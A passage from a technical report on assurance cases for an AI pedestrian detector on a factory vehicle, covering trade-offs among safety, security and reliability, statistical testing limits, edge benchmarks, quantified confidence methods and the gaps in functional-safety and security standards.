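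- G1: The vehicle is acceptable for use in the hall.
  - S1: Argue over each concern, then over the trade-offs.
    - G2 (safety): The vehicle fails to stop for a person in at most 1 in 100,000 demands.
      - G2.1: The detector and the backup rarely miss the same person. E1: joint trials.
      - G2.2: The vehicle can stop in the distance that remains. E2: braking trials with a full load.
      - G2.3: The vehicle runs the model and settings from the joint trials. Support: G3.1.
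    - G3 (security): The attacker cannot control the vehicle or obtain images of workers.
      - G3.1: The vehicle loads only files that the operator has signed. E3: hired testers' attempts to load others.
      - G3.2: The attacker cannot read or forge internal messages. E4: a review of the encryption and keys.
    - G4 (reliability): The vehicle makes at most 10 needless stops per shift. E5: logs from a two-week trial.
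    - G5 (trade-offs): The accepted trade-offs leave every concern above its threshold.
      - S2: Argue over each resource or setting that several concerns share.
        - G5.1: With all protections running, detector results arrive within 100 ms. E6: timing measurements on the board.
        - G5.2: The same detector setting satisfies G2 and G4. E7: misses and needless stops from the same trials.
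        - G5.3: An attacker who floods the network from one access point can stop at most 5 of the 40 vehicles. E8: flooding tests.

G5 adds the requirement that one configuration satisfy G2, G3 and G4 at the same time. Without it, each of those three could be true of a different vehicle. For example, the safety team might have tested the detector with a low threshold and the reliability team with a high one.

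"Above its threshold" means at least as good as the minimum the factory has set. Each threshold has its own scale. For safety, it is at most 1 failure in 100,000 demands. For security, it is set by the attacker described in the context, which is similar to what Bloomfield and Rushby call a design basis threat. Making only two needless stops per shift does not help a vehicle meet G3, and G1 fails if an intruder can load an unsigned model, however well the vehicle does on everything else.

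#### When the encryption changes

Suppose the slowest detector result in the timing measurements takes 92 ms, including 8 ms for encryption. The security team then adopts a stronger encryption method that takes 20 ms. The evidence for G3.2 improves, but the slowest result now takes 92 − 8 + 20 = 104 ms, so G5.1 is false.

The change must reopen G5.1, because the timing measurements in E6 used the old encryption. It must also reopen G4, because the timer stops the vehicle whenever a result is late. The fault would first appear as a reliability problem, with vehicles stopping repeatedly for no visible reason. A technician who did not know about the encryption might fix that by setting the timer to 120 ms. The vehicle would then travel up to 18 cm before it reacted, instead of the 15 cm assumed in the braking calculation.

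A white paper from fortiss, a German research institute, describes the same kind of mistake, in which security engineers join a project from the start but propose mechanisms without considering that an unreasonable delay could damage the safety argument.

#### The coordinated form

In the coordinated form, the safety team takes G2, the security team G3 and the reliability team G4, each as the top goal of its own case. G5 becomes a list of agreements between the teams. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes a suitable arrangement for components from different suppliers, in which each case lists its guarantees to others and its demands on them. The manufacturer then checks that every demand has a matching guarantee.

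| Agreement | Who guarantees it | Who relies on it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle loads only signed files | Security | Safety | A leaked key, a new flaw in the checking software, or six months without a review |
| Encryption adds at most 8 ms to a result | Security | Safety and reliability | A new encryption method, key length, software library or board |
| The detector keeps the agreed setting | Safety | Reliability | A new model or a change in the setting |
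| Flooding from one access point stops at most 5 vehicles | Security | Reliability | A new access point or a change in the timer |

Under the second agreement, the security team must consult the others before introducing a 20 ms method, which it would otherwise have no reason to mention. The others might accept the method if they can save 4 ms elsewhere, for instance by repeating fewer of the network's layers. Timing measurements would then have to confirm the new total.

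The combined case can fail in the same way. If nobody connected the encryption in G3.2 with the timing in G5.1, an engineer could update one and not the other, even though both are in the same document. Combined and separate cases both depend on an earlier analysis of how the concerns interact.

### What the AI case methods cover

Several methods exist for building a safety case for AI, and the factory could use parts of them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed for a learned detector. Its six stages run from setting the component's safety requirements to deploying it. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the vehicle's overall safety requirements must come from elsewhere.

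AMLAS includes security requirements only if they influence how safety-critical the model's output is. An adversarial pattern on a pallet therefore belongs in the assurance case, and the guidance lists adversarial behaviour among the causes of bad inputs. Theft of the model or of workers' images would normally fall outside the case. This is a narrow form of security-informed safety, in which security matters only for its effect on safety.

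The guidance treats reliability similarly. Hawkins and colleagues require the model to cope with variations such as sensor failure, and recognise that a safe system with poor overall performance would be unfit for purpose. A limit of 10 needless stops per shift would still need a separate justification, unless the stops were dangerous.

One of their examples shows how the limits of an edge device can constrain a remedy for unreliable results. A pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this for every image, so the system looks at several consecutive images and uses the majority result. If the detector were right about each image 80% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right about 94% of the time. But a mechanic who is crouching in one image is likely to be crouching in all five, so the errors would not be independent. Collecting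 the images also takes time. At ten images a second, the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and the factory vehicle travels 60 cm in between.

AMLAS does address some edge constraints directly. Engineers must check that the target hardware suits the model, and if it lacks the computing power, they may have to develop a different model. They must also consider delays in getting data over external networks. In one example, for a vehicle control loop, the worst-case execution time must stay within its limit in every scenario. Engineers must also repeat the deployment stage for each update. However, AMLAS leaves others to develop the claim that the platform used for testing represents the one that will run the model. That claim matters a great deal at the edge because, without support for it, an engineer could test the full network on a server and deploy a compressed version that behaves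 differently.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues is broader. It connects a safety case for the model to one for the whole system, and both to an ethical argument. Whoever writes the ethical argument must weigh benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy, justify the trade-offs, and rule out arrangements in which some people bear the risks and get none of the benefits. At the factory, this would raise an issue that G5 does not cover. The owner gains from faster vehicles while the mechanics in the aisle take the risk, so the mechanics or their representatives should have a say in setting the thresholds.

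None of the BIG argument's four main parts is devoted to security or reliability, but the argument can cover both when it addresses the system's hazards and protective measures. For example, Habli and colleagues suggest that a monitor could stop an AI component from sending a drone's propellers commands for sudden, large changes of direction. This would reduce the risk of a collision and make the drone more reliable.

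They also give an example of edge AI, a neural network on board a satellite that detects wildfires and sends alerts to the ground. Running it on the satellite avoids the delay of transmitting every image. The network has four safety requirements. It must locate a fire to within 200 m, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, identify 95% of the active fires the instrument captures, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. These requirements describe what the emergency services need, and the satellite's power and memory limit how the engineers can provide it. A combined case would need a claim like G5.1 that the network meets all four requirements within those limits.

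*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the three methods. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case can use and provides templates for assembling them. It mainly addresses generative and agentic AI, whose abilities developers often discover only after training, and its case study is a system that evaluates tenders for a government. Its reusable patterns cover newly discovered abilities, comparison with an existing system when nobody knows the right answer, continual updates, and thresholds for accepting risk.

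The last two patterns are the most relevant to the factory. Lee and colleagues want authors to link safety claims to live measurements and revise the case as the system changes. G5.1 needs this when the encryption changes. They also warn that a supplier may update a model outside the system owner's control. If the factory bought its detector as a service, E1 could become out of date even if no one at the factory changed anything.

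The team writing the vehicle's assurance case could use AMLAS to develop G2.1, the BIG argument to justify the thresholds behind G5, and Lee and colleagues' update pattern to decide when to reopen a claim. For G3, the team would do better to start from security sources. Bloomfield and colleagues, for instance, match the claims in their outline to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. For the claim that the device is configured properly, they list controls such as giving each user only the access they need and analysing the security impact of every change. The vehicle's team would have to add the timing impact to that analysis.

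## What can be measured, and why do the measures not combine?

To show that the factory vehicle meets the limits in its assurance case, engineers need measurements, and every measurement holds only under certain conditions.

| Concern | Measure | Unit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous hardware failures | Failures per hour | Random failures of known parts, averaged over their operating life |
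| Safety | Failures to stop for a person | Failures per demand | Scenes from normal use, one version of the model |
| Security | Attack feasibility | A rating, such as "low" or "high" | An attacker with an assumed amount of time, skill, equipment and access |
| Security | Security level | A level, often from 1 to 4 | Attackers up to a stated strength |
| Security | Accuracy under attack | Per cent | One attack method and a maximum change to the input |
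| Reliability | Accuracy under injected faults | Per cent | One type, number and location of faults |
| Reliability | Worst-case latency | Milliseconds | One board, temperature and competing workload |
| Resource use | Energy per inference | Millijoules | One board and power setting |

The ratings and levels from standards only give a ranking. Level 4 is stronger than level 2, but not twice as strong, so averaging them makes no sense.

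Percentages are also hard to combine. The 91.2% that Dangarikar and Merkel's digit classifier scored on attacked images, for example, is its accuracy once an attack is under way. To combine attacks with ordinary misses, an engineer would need

P(miss) = P(attack) × P(miss | attack) + P(no attack) × P(miss | no attack).

Tests can estimate the chance of a miss in each situation but, as with the attack-fault tree, not the chance of an attack.

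### Failure-rate targets in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 uses four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard's hardware part (ISO, 2018) sets targets for how often random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. Secondary sources sometimes misreport these targets. The table compares the targets with the figures that Ranjbar and colleagues attribute to the standard.

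| Level | Target in ISO 26262, per hour | Figure in Ranjbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A | None | 10⁻⁵ |

An engineer who relied on the last column for ASIL B would accept hardware that fails ten times as often as the target allows. But the standard recommends the target for B without requiring it, and it lets engineers derive a target from a similar, well-trusted design instead. ISO also notes that the values have no "absolute significance" and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones.

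These targets cover only random hardware failures, and ISO excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from this part of the standard. If the vehicle's detector misses a crouching mechanic while every chip is working, the miss does not count towards the failure rate.

Engineers usually use calculation to show that hardware meets such a target. They take each part's failure rate from an industry handbook, field returns or structured expert judgement, and work out how the failures combine. No handbook lists how often a neural network misses people who crouch, so they have to rely on testing for the detector.

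### How many trials a limit requires

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each demand and that the demands are independent. The chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough failure-free demands that a system with probability p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

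The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Showing that the vehicle meets its limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 demands without a failure. A fleet of forty vehicles that together face 2,000 demands a day would need 150 days. For a limit of one in a million, the fleet would need 3 million demands, which would take about four years. A single failure during testing raises the number of demands required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the limit.

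The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. To support the ASIL D figure of one failure in 100 million hours by testing alone, a vehicle would have to run for 300 million hours without failing, which is about 34,000 years. Forty vehicles running continuously would need more than 850 years.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by testing the detector and the backup separately. Showing that each fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes only 3,000 trials of each. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one in a million for both failing on the same demand, provided that they have no shared cause of failure, such as steam in the aisle.

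### Attackers and updates

The calculation also assumes that the test scenes resemble the scenes the vehicle will meet. The detector's miss probability is an average over those scenes,

p = Σ P(x) · f(x),

where P(x) is how often scene x occurs in normal use, and f(x) is 1 if the detector misses a person in that scene and 0 if it does not. An attacker can change P. Suppose that a certain printed pattern hides people from the detector, and that something like it turns up by chance once in a billion demands. Three million trials would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Somebody who sticks the pattern on a pallet can make it appear in every demand on that aisle, and the detector then misses everyone there.

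If engineers could show that an attacker cannot make any scene more than c times as frequent as normal, the miss probability would be at most c × p. With c = 10, a limit of 1 in a million would rise to 1 in 100,000, which might be tolerable. For the printed pattern, c is a billion, so the limit is useless.

More random trials do not solve this problem. For small networks, researchers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size alters the output. Such a proof covers every attack within that limit. But a printed pattern changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so it would usually exceed the limit.

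A model update also undermines the calculation, because the earlier trials tested a different network. If the operator updates the detector every month and restarts the count, the fleet collects about 60,000 demands per version. Even with no failures, these demands support a limit of 1 in 20,000, which is five times what the assurance case allows. To reuse the earlier trials, the engineers need a separate argument that the new version is no worse.

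### A measured worst case

Timing tests have a similar problem with rare events. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a search for the "maximum guaranteed inference latency" of several image models. The search program runs inferences in batches of 1,000 and shortens the time allowed for each inference until one overruns. It also uses three validation batches.

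If 3,000 inferences all finish on time, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will be late. A vehicle that processes ten images a second could still have a late result every 100 seconds. The 95% estimate also assumes that delays are independent, but a hot chip may delay hundreds of results in a row.

Inference time also depends on what else the device is running during the test. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, ran an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board. On the graphics processor, inference took 1.23 ms on average, and the slowest of 500 results was 3.92 ms. With another program putting light pressure on the memory, the average rose by 20%, to 1.47 ms, but the slowest of 2,000 results was 6.79 ms. More samples make an extreme value more likely,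 so the extra load may not explain all of that increase.

Swami and Chougule also checked the board's own timing records. The software switched an electrical signal on before each inference and off afterwards, and a separate instrument recorded the signal. In three runs with heavy writing to storage, the software recorded all 100 inferences as complete. The instrument recorded no inference pulses in one run, about 60 in another, and nothing at all in the last. The researchers do not know why, and in the last run the fault may have been in the computer that stored the recordings. Three runs are too few to show how common the problem is, but the vehicle's engineers still have good reason to check the 100 ms limit with an independent instrument while the storage is busy.

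### The problem with total scores

A buyer comparing two devices may want a single score for each device. Suppose the buyer scores safety, security and reliability out of 100, weights them at 40%, 30% and 30%, and considers anything below 70 unacceptable.

| | Weight | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 80 | 95 |
| Security | 30% | 75 | 30 |
| Reliability | 30% | 75 | 100 |
| Total | | 77 | 77 |

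Device B loads unsigned model files, so anyone who reaches its update link can replace the detector. Its excellent reliability does not prevent this, yet its total equals Device A's.

Changing the weights does not help. A device with 69 points for security and 100 for everything else is unacceptable, while one with 70 for everything is just acceptable. If w is the weight of security, the first device's total is 100 − 31w, which is below 70 only if w is more than about 97%. Safety would need more than about 97% for the same reason, but the weights must add up to 100%.

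The total also depends on how the buyer converts measurements into points. A device that stops for 99.999% of people fails ten times as often as one that stops for 99.9999%. If the score is the percentage itself, the two differ by less than a thousandth of a point. On a logarithmic scale that gives ten points for every tenfold reduction in failures, they score 50 and 60.

Averages can mislead even within one concern. The single-point fault metric in ISO 26262 is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that is harmless or that safety mechanisms deal with. For ASIL D the target is at least 99%. Suppose that a system's connectors fail 1,000 times per billion hours and the mechanisms cover 99.5% of those failures, while its processor fails 5 times per billion hours and has no coverage at all. The system's overall score is

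(1,000 × 0.995 + 5 × 0) / 1,005 ≈ 99.0%,

so it passes. ISO warns about this effect and suggests separate targets for different kinds of hardware. For ASIL C and D, the standard also requires a specific justification for parts with low coverage, so the processor should not escape attention.

### Thresholds, profiles and expected harm

Thresholds avoid the trade-off in the table, because Device B fails on security whatever its other scores. They help less when several devices pass, since a pass does not distinguish a device that barely meets the threshold from one that far exceeds it.

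A profile shows all the measurements side by side. *Pareto Optimal Benchmarking of AI Models on ARM Cortex Processors* (2026) does this for accuracy, latency and energy on small processors. The factory would still need thresholds to narrow the choice, as it would with the Pareto front.

Expected harm, the sum of each event's probability multiplied by the harm it would cause, puts accidents and attacks on one scale. At 2,000 demands a day, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 means about seven failures to stop per year. If one in twenty of these injures somebody, the factory can expect about 0.37 injuries a year from accidents, and might therefore choose a stricter limit.

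Suppose that an intruder who took over the fleet would injure ten people, and that experts' estimates of the yearly probability range from 0.1% to 10%. Attacks then add between 0.01 and 1 injury a year. The total is between 0.38 and 1.37, and nearly all of that range comes from the experts' disagreement. Calculating expected harm also requires a common unit for different losses, and people may reasonably refuse to say how many stolen images of workers are as bad as a broken leg. Expected harm is more useful for setting a safety threshold than for ranking devices on every concern.

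### What edge benchmarks report

Benchmarks could at least provide the profile if they tested every concern on the same device and model. MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark for microcontrollers, began in 2021 with four small tasks, including recognising spoken keywords and detecting whether a person is in an image. Participants report latency and accuracy, and can also report energy use, but they do not attack the model or inject faults.

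*EdgeCraft* (2026) has a broader benchmark of 50 tasks, but it too reports task quality, latency and energy. Its latency figure is the 95th percentile, so one result in twenty may take longer. This is reasonable for a phone app, but a vehicle that processes ten images a second could get a slow result every two seconds.

Test conditions can be hard to verify. *Online AI Benchmarking on Remote Board Farms* (2025) describes an edge benchmark whose participants follow the same procedure but run the tests at their own facilities, with no remote check of the hardware setup.

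*A Benchmark Suite to Evaluate DNN’s Resilience*, by Bolchini, Bosio and colleagues, provides 16 image models for testing resilience to faults, with their training recipes and lists of faults to inject. The group, from Politecnico di Milano and universities in Turin and Lyon, simulates weights with bits stuck at 0 or 1 and compares the outputs with those of the undamaged model. The suite does not cover attacks, latency or energy.

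Its results show why a fault-tolerance score needs careful interpretation. One test ran the same image segmentation model in two software frameworks. In PyTorch, 79.9% of faults had no effect on the output and 1.35% were critical, meaning they changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a class of object appear or disappear. In TensorFlow, 88.69% had no effect but 2.31% were critical. TensorFlow therefore scores better on the share of harmless faults, even though its rate of critical faults was about 70% higher.

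MargisBench may come closer to a combined benchmark. SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* (2026) lists it as a framework by Cinque, Brunello and Cangiano for assessing model optimisations and isolation at the edge. Testing optimisations and isolation together would help the vehicle's engineers learn how much isolation slows a compressed model. But isolation is only one part of security, and the title mentions neither faults nor hazards.

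None of these benchmarks is known to report safety, security and reliability for the same device and model. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026) finds a similar problem in existing performance suites, which usually test accuracy, latency, memory and power separately and so rarely show when improving one causes a failure elsewhere.

A better benchmark could test one compressed model on one board, measuring accuracy, latency and energy on ordinary images, under attack and under faults. It still could not measure the vehicle's safety, which also depends on the brakes, the backup and where people walk. But the engineers could use its results as evidence in the safety case, and they could not get that evidence by combining results from different models and boards.

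### Putting a number on confidence in an argument

An assurance case also depends on judgements, such as whether the test scenes resemble the factory. Some researchers want to quantify how well the whole argument supports its top claim. This measure of confidence is different from a failure probability. For example, an engineer might be 90% confident that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

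Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W),

where W is usually 2. Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Without any observations the uncertainty is 1, so the method distinguishes ignorance from evidence that a claim is false.

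Each step of the argument also gets an opinion about how well the evidence supports the conclusion. In the researchers' example, that opinion has a belief of 0.95. Evidence with a belief of 0.9 then gives the claim above it a belief of 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. Other rules combine claims that must all be true, alternative claims, and several pieces of evidence for one claim. The top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

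Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because the argument has three steps and each is assumed to contribute a factor of 0.95 (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Ten such steps would reduce it to 0.60, so the result depends partly on the choice of how many steps to write down.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their rules require independent evidence, but that real evidence often isn't independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. The vehicle's case has this problem because it measures the detector's misses and needless stops in the same trials. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the use of subjective logic to systems in operation, where confidence may change as new evidence arrives.

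Ordinary probabilities are also hard to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each supporting claim, or add up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because confidence in the top claim always comes out very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) found that six published arguments had an average of 110 pieces of evidence each. If an assessor were 99% confident in each piece, multiplication would give a confidence of 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33, and adding the doubts (110 × 0.01 = 1.1) would leave none.

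The newer method considers why a claim has several supports. Two different kinds of test that address the same worry can raise confidence, but two claims that cover different situations must both hold. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate numbers only after reviewers have checked the logic and looked for reasons the argument might be wrong.

#### Objections

The main critique is by Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reviewed 12 techniques and found that nine could give implausible results. Proponents had usually offered one example with a plausible result, which cannot show that a technique works in general.

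One of the 12 techniques calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof about the software. If the proof is flawless but the specification is certainly wrong, equal weights give medium confidence in software that does the wrong thing. Averaging within an argument therefore has the same problem as a total score.

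Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They also defend the use of numbers in principle, pointing out that people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, with serious consequences. But they accept that numbers can also do harm, as when managers relied on risk estimates before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' concerns about the seals. Avoiding known counterexamples does not show that the method's results are accurate. The controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway ask for would be a better test.

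Practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom spoke positively about such methods.

One obstacle is the extra work. Diemert and Weber estimate that quantifying an argument with about 350 elements takes 13, 14 or 26 hours, depending on the method. Their own method, Certus, is the fastest. The estimates assume five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which accounts for most of the time. Nobody could assess the vehicle's joint trials properly in five minutes. At half an hour per item, Certus would take about 68 hours.

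The numbers may still be useful for comparisons. If the engineers' confidence in the signature check is much lower than in the braking trials, they know where more evidence would help most. A single figure for the whole case would hide that difference, because confidence of 0.99 in safety and 0.5 in security multiplies to about 0.5, as does confidence of 0.7 in each.

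## What do standards and laws require, and where are the gaps?

Customers and regulators will compare the factory vehicle's assurance case with published standards. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them binding, and their force also depends on the type of document. An International Standard or a Technical Specification can contain requirements, which use "shall", and recommendations, which use "should". A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a provisional document that a committee issues when industry needs something quickly. A Technical Report contains only information and guidance, so a manufacturer can comply with every standard without following it.

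### What each standard asks for

The vehicle's backup stop is a safety function, meaning it brings the machine to a safe state when something dangerous happens. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, engineers analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign it one of four safety integrity levels. A higher level means a lower permitted failure rate and stricter rules for design, testing and independent review. ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles, and IEC 62061 covers machinery control systems. Driverless industrial trucks like the factory vehicle also have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4.

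ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough, such as a working camera that fails to detect a mechanic in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the ones they know, search for others, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so engineers have to use a security standard to address threats such as a printed pattern that makes the detector output "no person".

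IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial automation. Engineers divide a system into zones whose parts need similar protection, and control the connections between zones. Each zone gets a target security level from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against attackers with specialised skills and extensive resources. Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers road vehicles, engineers rate how much damage each attack could do and how feasible it is, then reduce the risks that are too high. Neither standard includes a test for printed patterns that fool a neural network.

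#### AI in a safety function

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I components using existing functional safety standards. Class II components also need other methods, such as additional testing. For Class III components, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III.

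The report also sorts components by how the system uses them. The factory vehicle's detector could have any of three usage levels, depending on the design:

| Role of the detector | Usage level | What the engineers can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| It decides when to make the safety stop | A1 | Existing standards only for Class I, additional requirements for Class II, nothing for Class III |
| Only the backup is a safety function, but the detector affects how often the backup has to act | C | The same, though the additional requirements may differ |
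| It cannot affect the safety function, because the designers have separated the two | D | Existing standards, whatever the class |

Relying only on the backup makes a design easier to justify but harder to build. The vehicle's case allows one failure to stop in 100,000 demands. If the detector gets no credit for preventing injuries, the backup has to meet that limit alone. The backup in the earlier attack-fault tree failed once in 1,000 demands, so it would have to be a hundred times as reliable.

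The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements to this guidance. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as a document to use together with functional safety standards, so Part 1 will not replace IEC 61508. The AI committee and the committee responsible for IEC 61508 are writing the series together.

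ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, already covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for an assurance argument. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance. The factory vehicle is not a road vehicle, but its engineers could use the same method.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys ways to assess it, and Part 2 explains how to prove it with formal methods. Part 3, which began with a ballot in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), covers statistical methods. These may be more useful for the vehicle because its detector is probably too large for most proofs.

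The table shows the status of the main documents in December 2026.

| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | International Standard | Edition 2 (2010), with edition 3 close to publication |
| ISO 26262 | International Standard | Edition 2 (2018) |
| ISO 21448 | International Standard | Edition 1 (2022) |
| IEC 62443 | Series of several kinds | Parts published at different dates |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | International Standard | Edition 1 (2021) |
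| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | Edition 1 (2024) |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical Specification | Three parts in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly Available Specification | Edition 1 (2024) |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Technical Report (Part 1), International Standard (Part 2) | Published in 2021 and 2023, with Part 3 in development |

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is further behind, as the comment period for the committee draft of its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed only in April 2026.

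### Joint evidence, or only communication?

Several of these standards connect safety with security. The current edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider foreseeable malicious acts when they identify hazards. If they find any such acts, the standard recommends a security threat analysis but does not require one.

The third edition may not strengthen the link. A member of the teams that maintain the standard wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list message from October 2022, that the draft "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. A later draft of the scope, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, has one note referring readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series for security, and another referring them to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating security with safety. Notes do not contain requirements, so a manufacturer could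 comply without reading any of these documents.

The automotive standards go slightly further. ISO 26262 requires a company to maintain communication channels between its functional safety and cybersecurity staff, and ISO/SAE 21434 contains a similar requirement. A regular meeting might satisfy both requirements, whatever the teams decide. Security engineers must also take their injury ratings from ISO 26262, so both teams rate a broken leg the same way whether a fault or an attacker caused it. Each standard requires its own assurance case, but neither requires a combined one.

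IEC TR 63069 (*Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, IEC, 2019) gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It introduces a "security environment", an area where all necessary security measures are in place and working. Safety engineers evaluate their safety functions assuming that those functions sit inside such an environment. Coordinated assurance cases work the same way, with the security team defending the safety team's assumptions. The report also covers higher-level risk assessment and trade-off analysis, but because it is only a Technical Report, the teams are not required to do either.

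A stronger version is in preparation. DIN's *Framework for safety and security* describes a project that began in April 2025 to write a Technical Specification, IEC TS 63069, with requirements as well as recommendations. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a provisional specification (PAS) for industrial control systems, already sets requirements for coordinating safety and security at certain stages of a system's life and is meant to prevent conflicts between them. Of the documents discussed here, it comes closest to requiring joint work, but it predates most AI standards and is not specific to learned components.

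Machinery has a separate link, from IEC 62061 to IEC TS 63074, *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related control systems* (2023). This specification covers malicious actions that could weaken a machine's safety functions. It excludes the design of individual devices and deliberate hardware changes, such as rewiring or swapping a component. In the factory vehicle's assurance case, the attacker may have ten minutes alone with a vehicle, enough to unplug a sensor or replace a circuit board. The engineers would need other guidance to address these attacks.

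IEC 62443 does contain one rule about conflicts. In systems that need high availability, security measures must not harm essential functions, including safety functions, unless a risk assessment supports the exception. If the vehicle's detector is part of a safety function and stronger encryption makes its results late, the security team must find a faster method or justify the delay. But the rule helps only if somebody measures the delay with every other protection running. It also doesn't cover conflicts between safety and production, such as a timer that lets an attacker stop the fleet.

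Guidance for AI is weaker still. TR 5469 describes the properties that make a system resilient to adversarial attacks as "contradictory" to those that ensure functional safety. It leaves the matter to "a higher level of system suitability considerations", without specifying who should decide or how. "Contradictory" is also too strong as a general description. Adversarial training may reduce fault tolerance, but a signature check on model files helps both safety and security.

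The same report suggests that engineers can sometimes omit protection if an attack could harm only the attacker. A worker who wears a pattern that hides people from the detector mainly endangers themselves, but a pattern on a pallet endangers everyone in the aisle.

### What the GuardAI review counted

GuardAI is an EU-funded research project on robust and secure edge AI for safety-critical uses. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) listed all 734 documents that five committees had published and all 152 still in draft. After screening titles and scopes for relevance to GuardAI, they kept 28 published documents and 19 drafts. They chose two of the published documents, Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, for close study.

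These numbers depend on which committees the reviewers searched, so they don't prove that only 3% of standards matter for edge AI, or that only two exist. Of the five committees, two write AI standards, two write security standards, and one writes testing standards. None is responsible for general functional safety, so IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 could not appear among the 886. IEC 62443 and ISO/SAE 21434 could not appear either, because other committees write them. TR 5469 is on the list only because an AI committee produced it.

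The 28 documents are more informative about what these committees have worked on. The reviewers class ten as covering data governance and quality, ten as security and four as robustness. The robustness documents include TR 5469 and the two parts of ISO/IEC 24029. Two of the security documents are general encryption standards. A manufacturer who used only this list would get much more help with labelling training images than with deciding whether a detector is safe enough.

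Mavroyiannos and colleagues also picked four drafts that the project might influence, and two of these combine safety with security. One is Part 1 of TS 22440, which is to include general considerations on how security threats affect an AI system's safety. The other is *AI Functional Safety and Security*, a report that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted as a project in June 2025. It is meant to cover how to give assurance that a design is both secure and safe. This is very close to what a combined case needs, but the report would not contain requirements because it is a Technical Report.

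### What EU law requires of the factory vehicle

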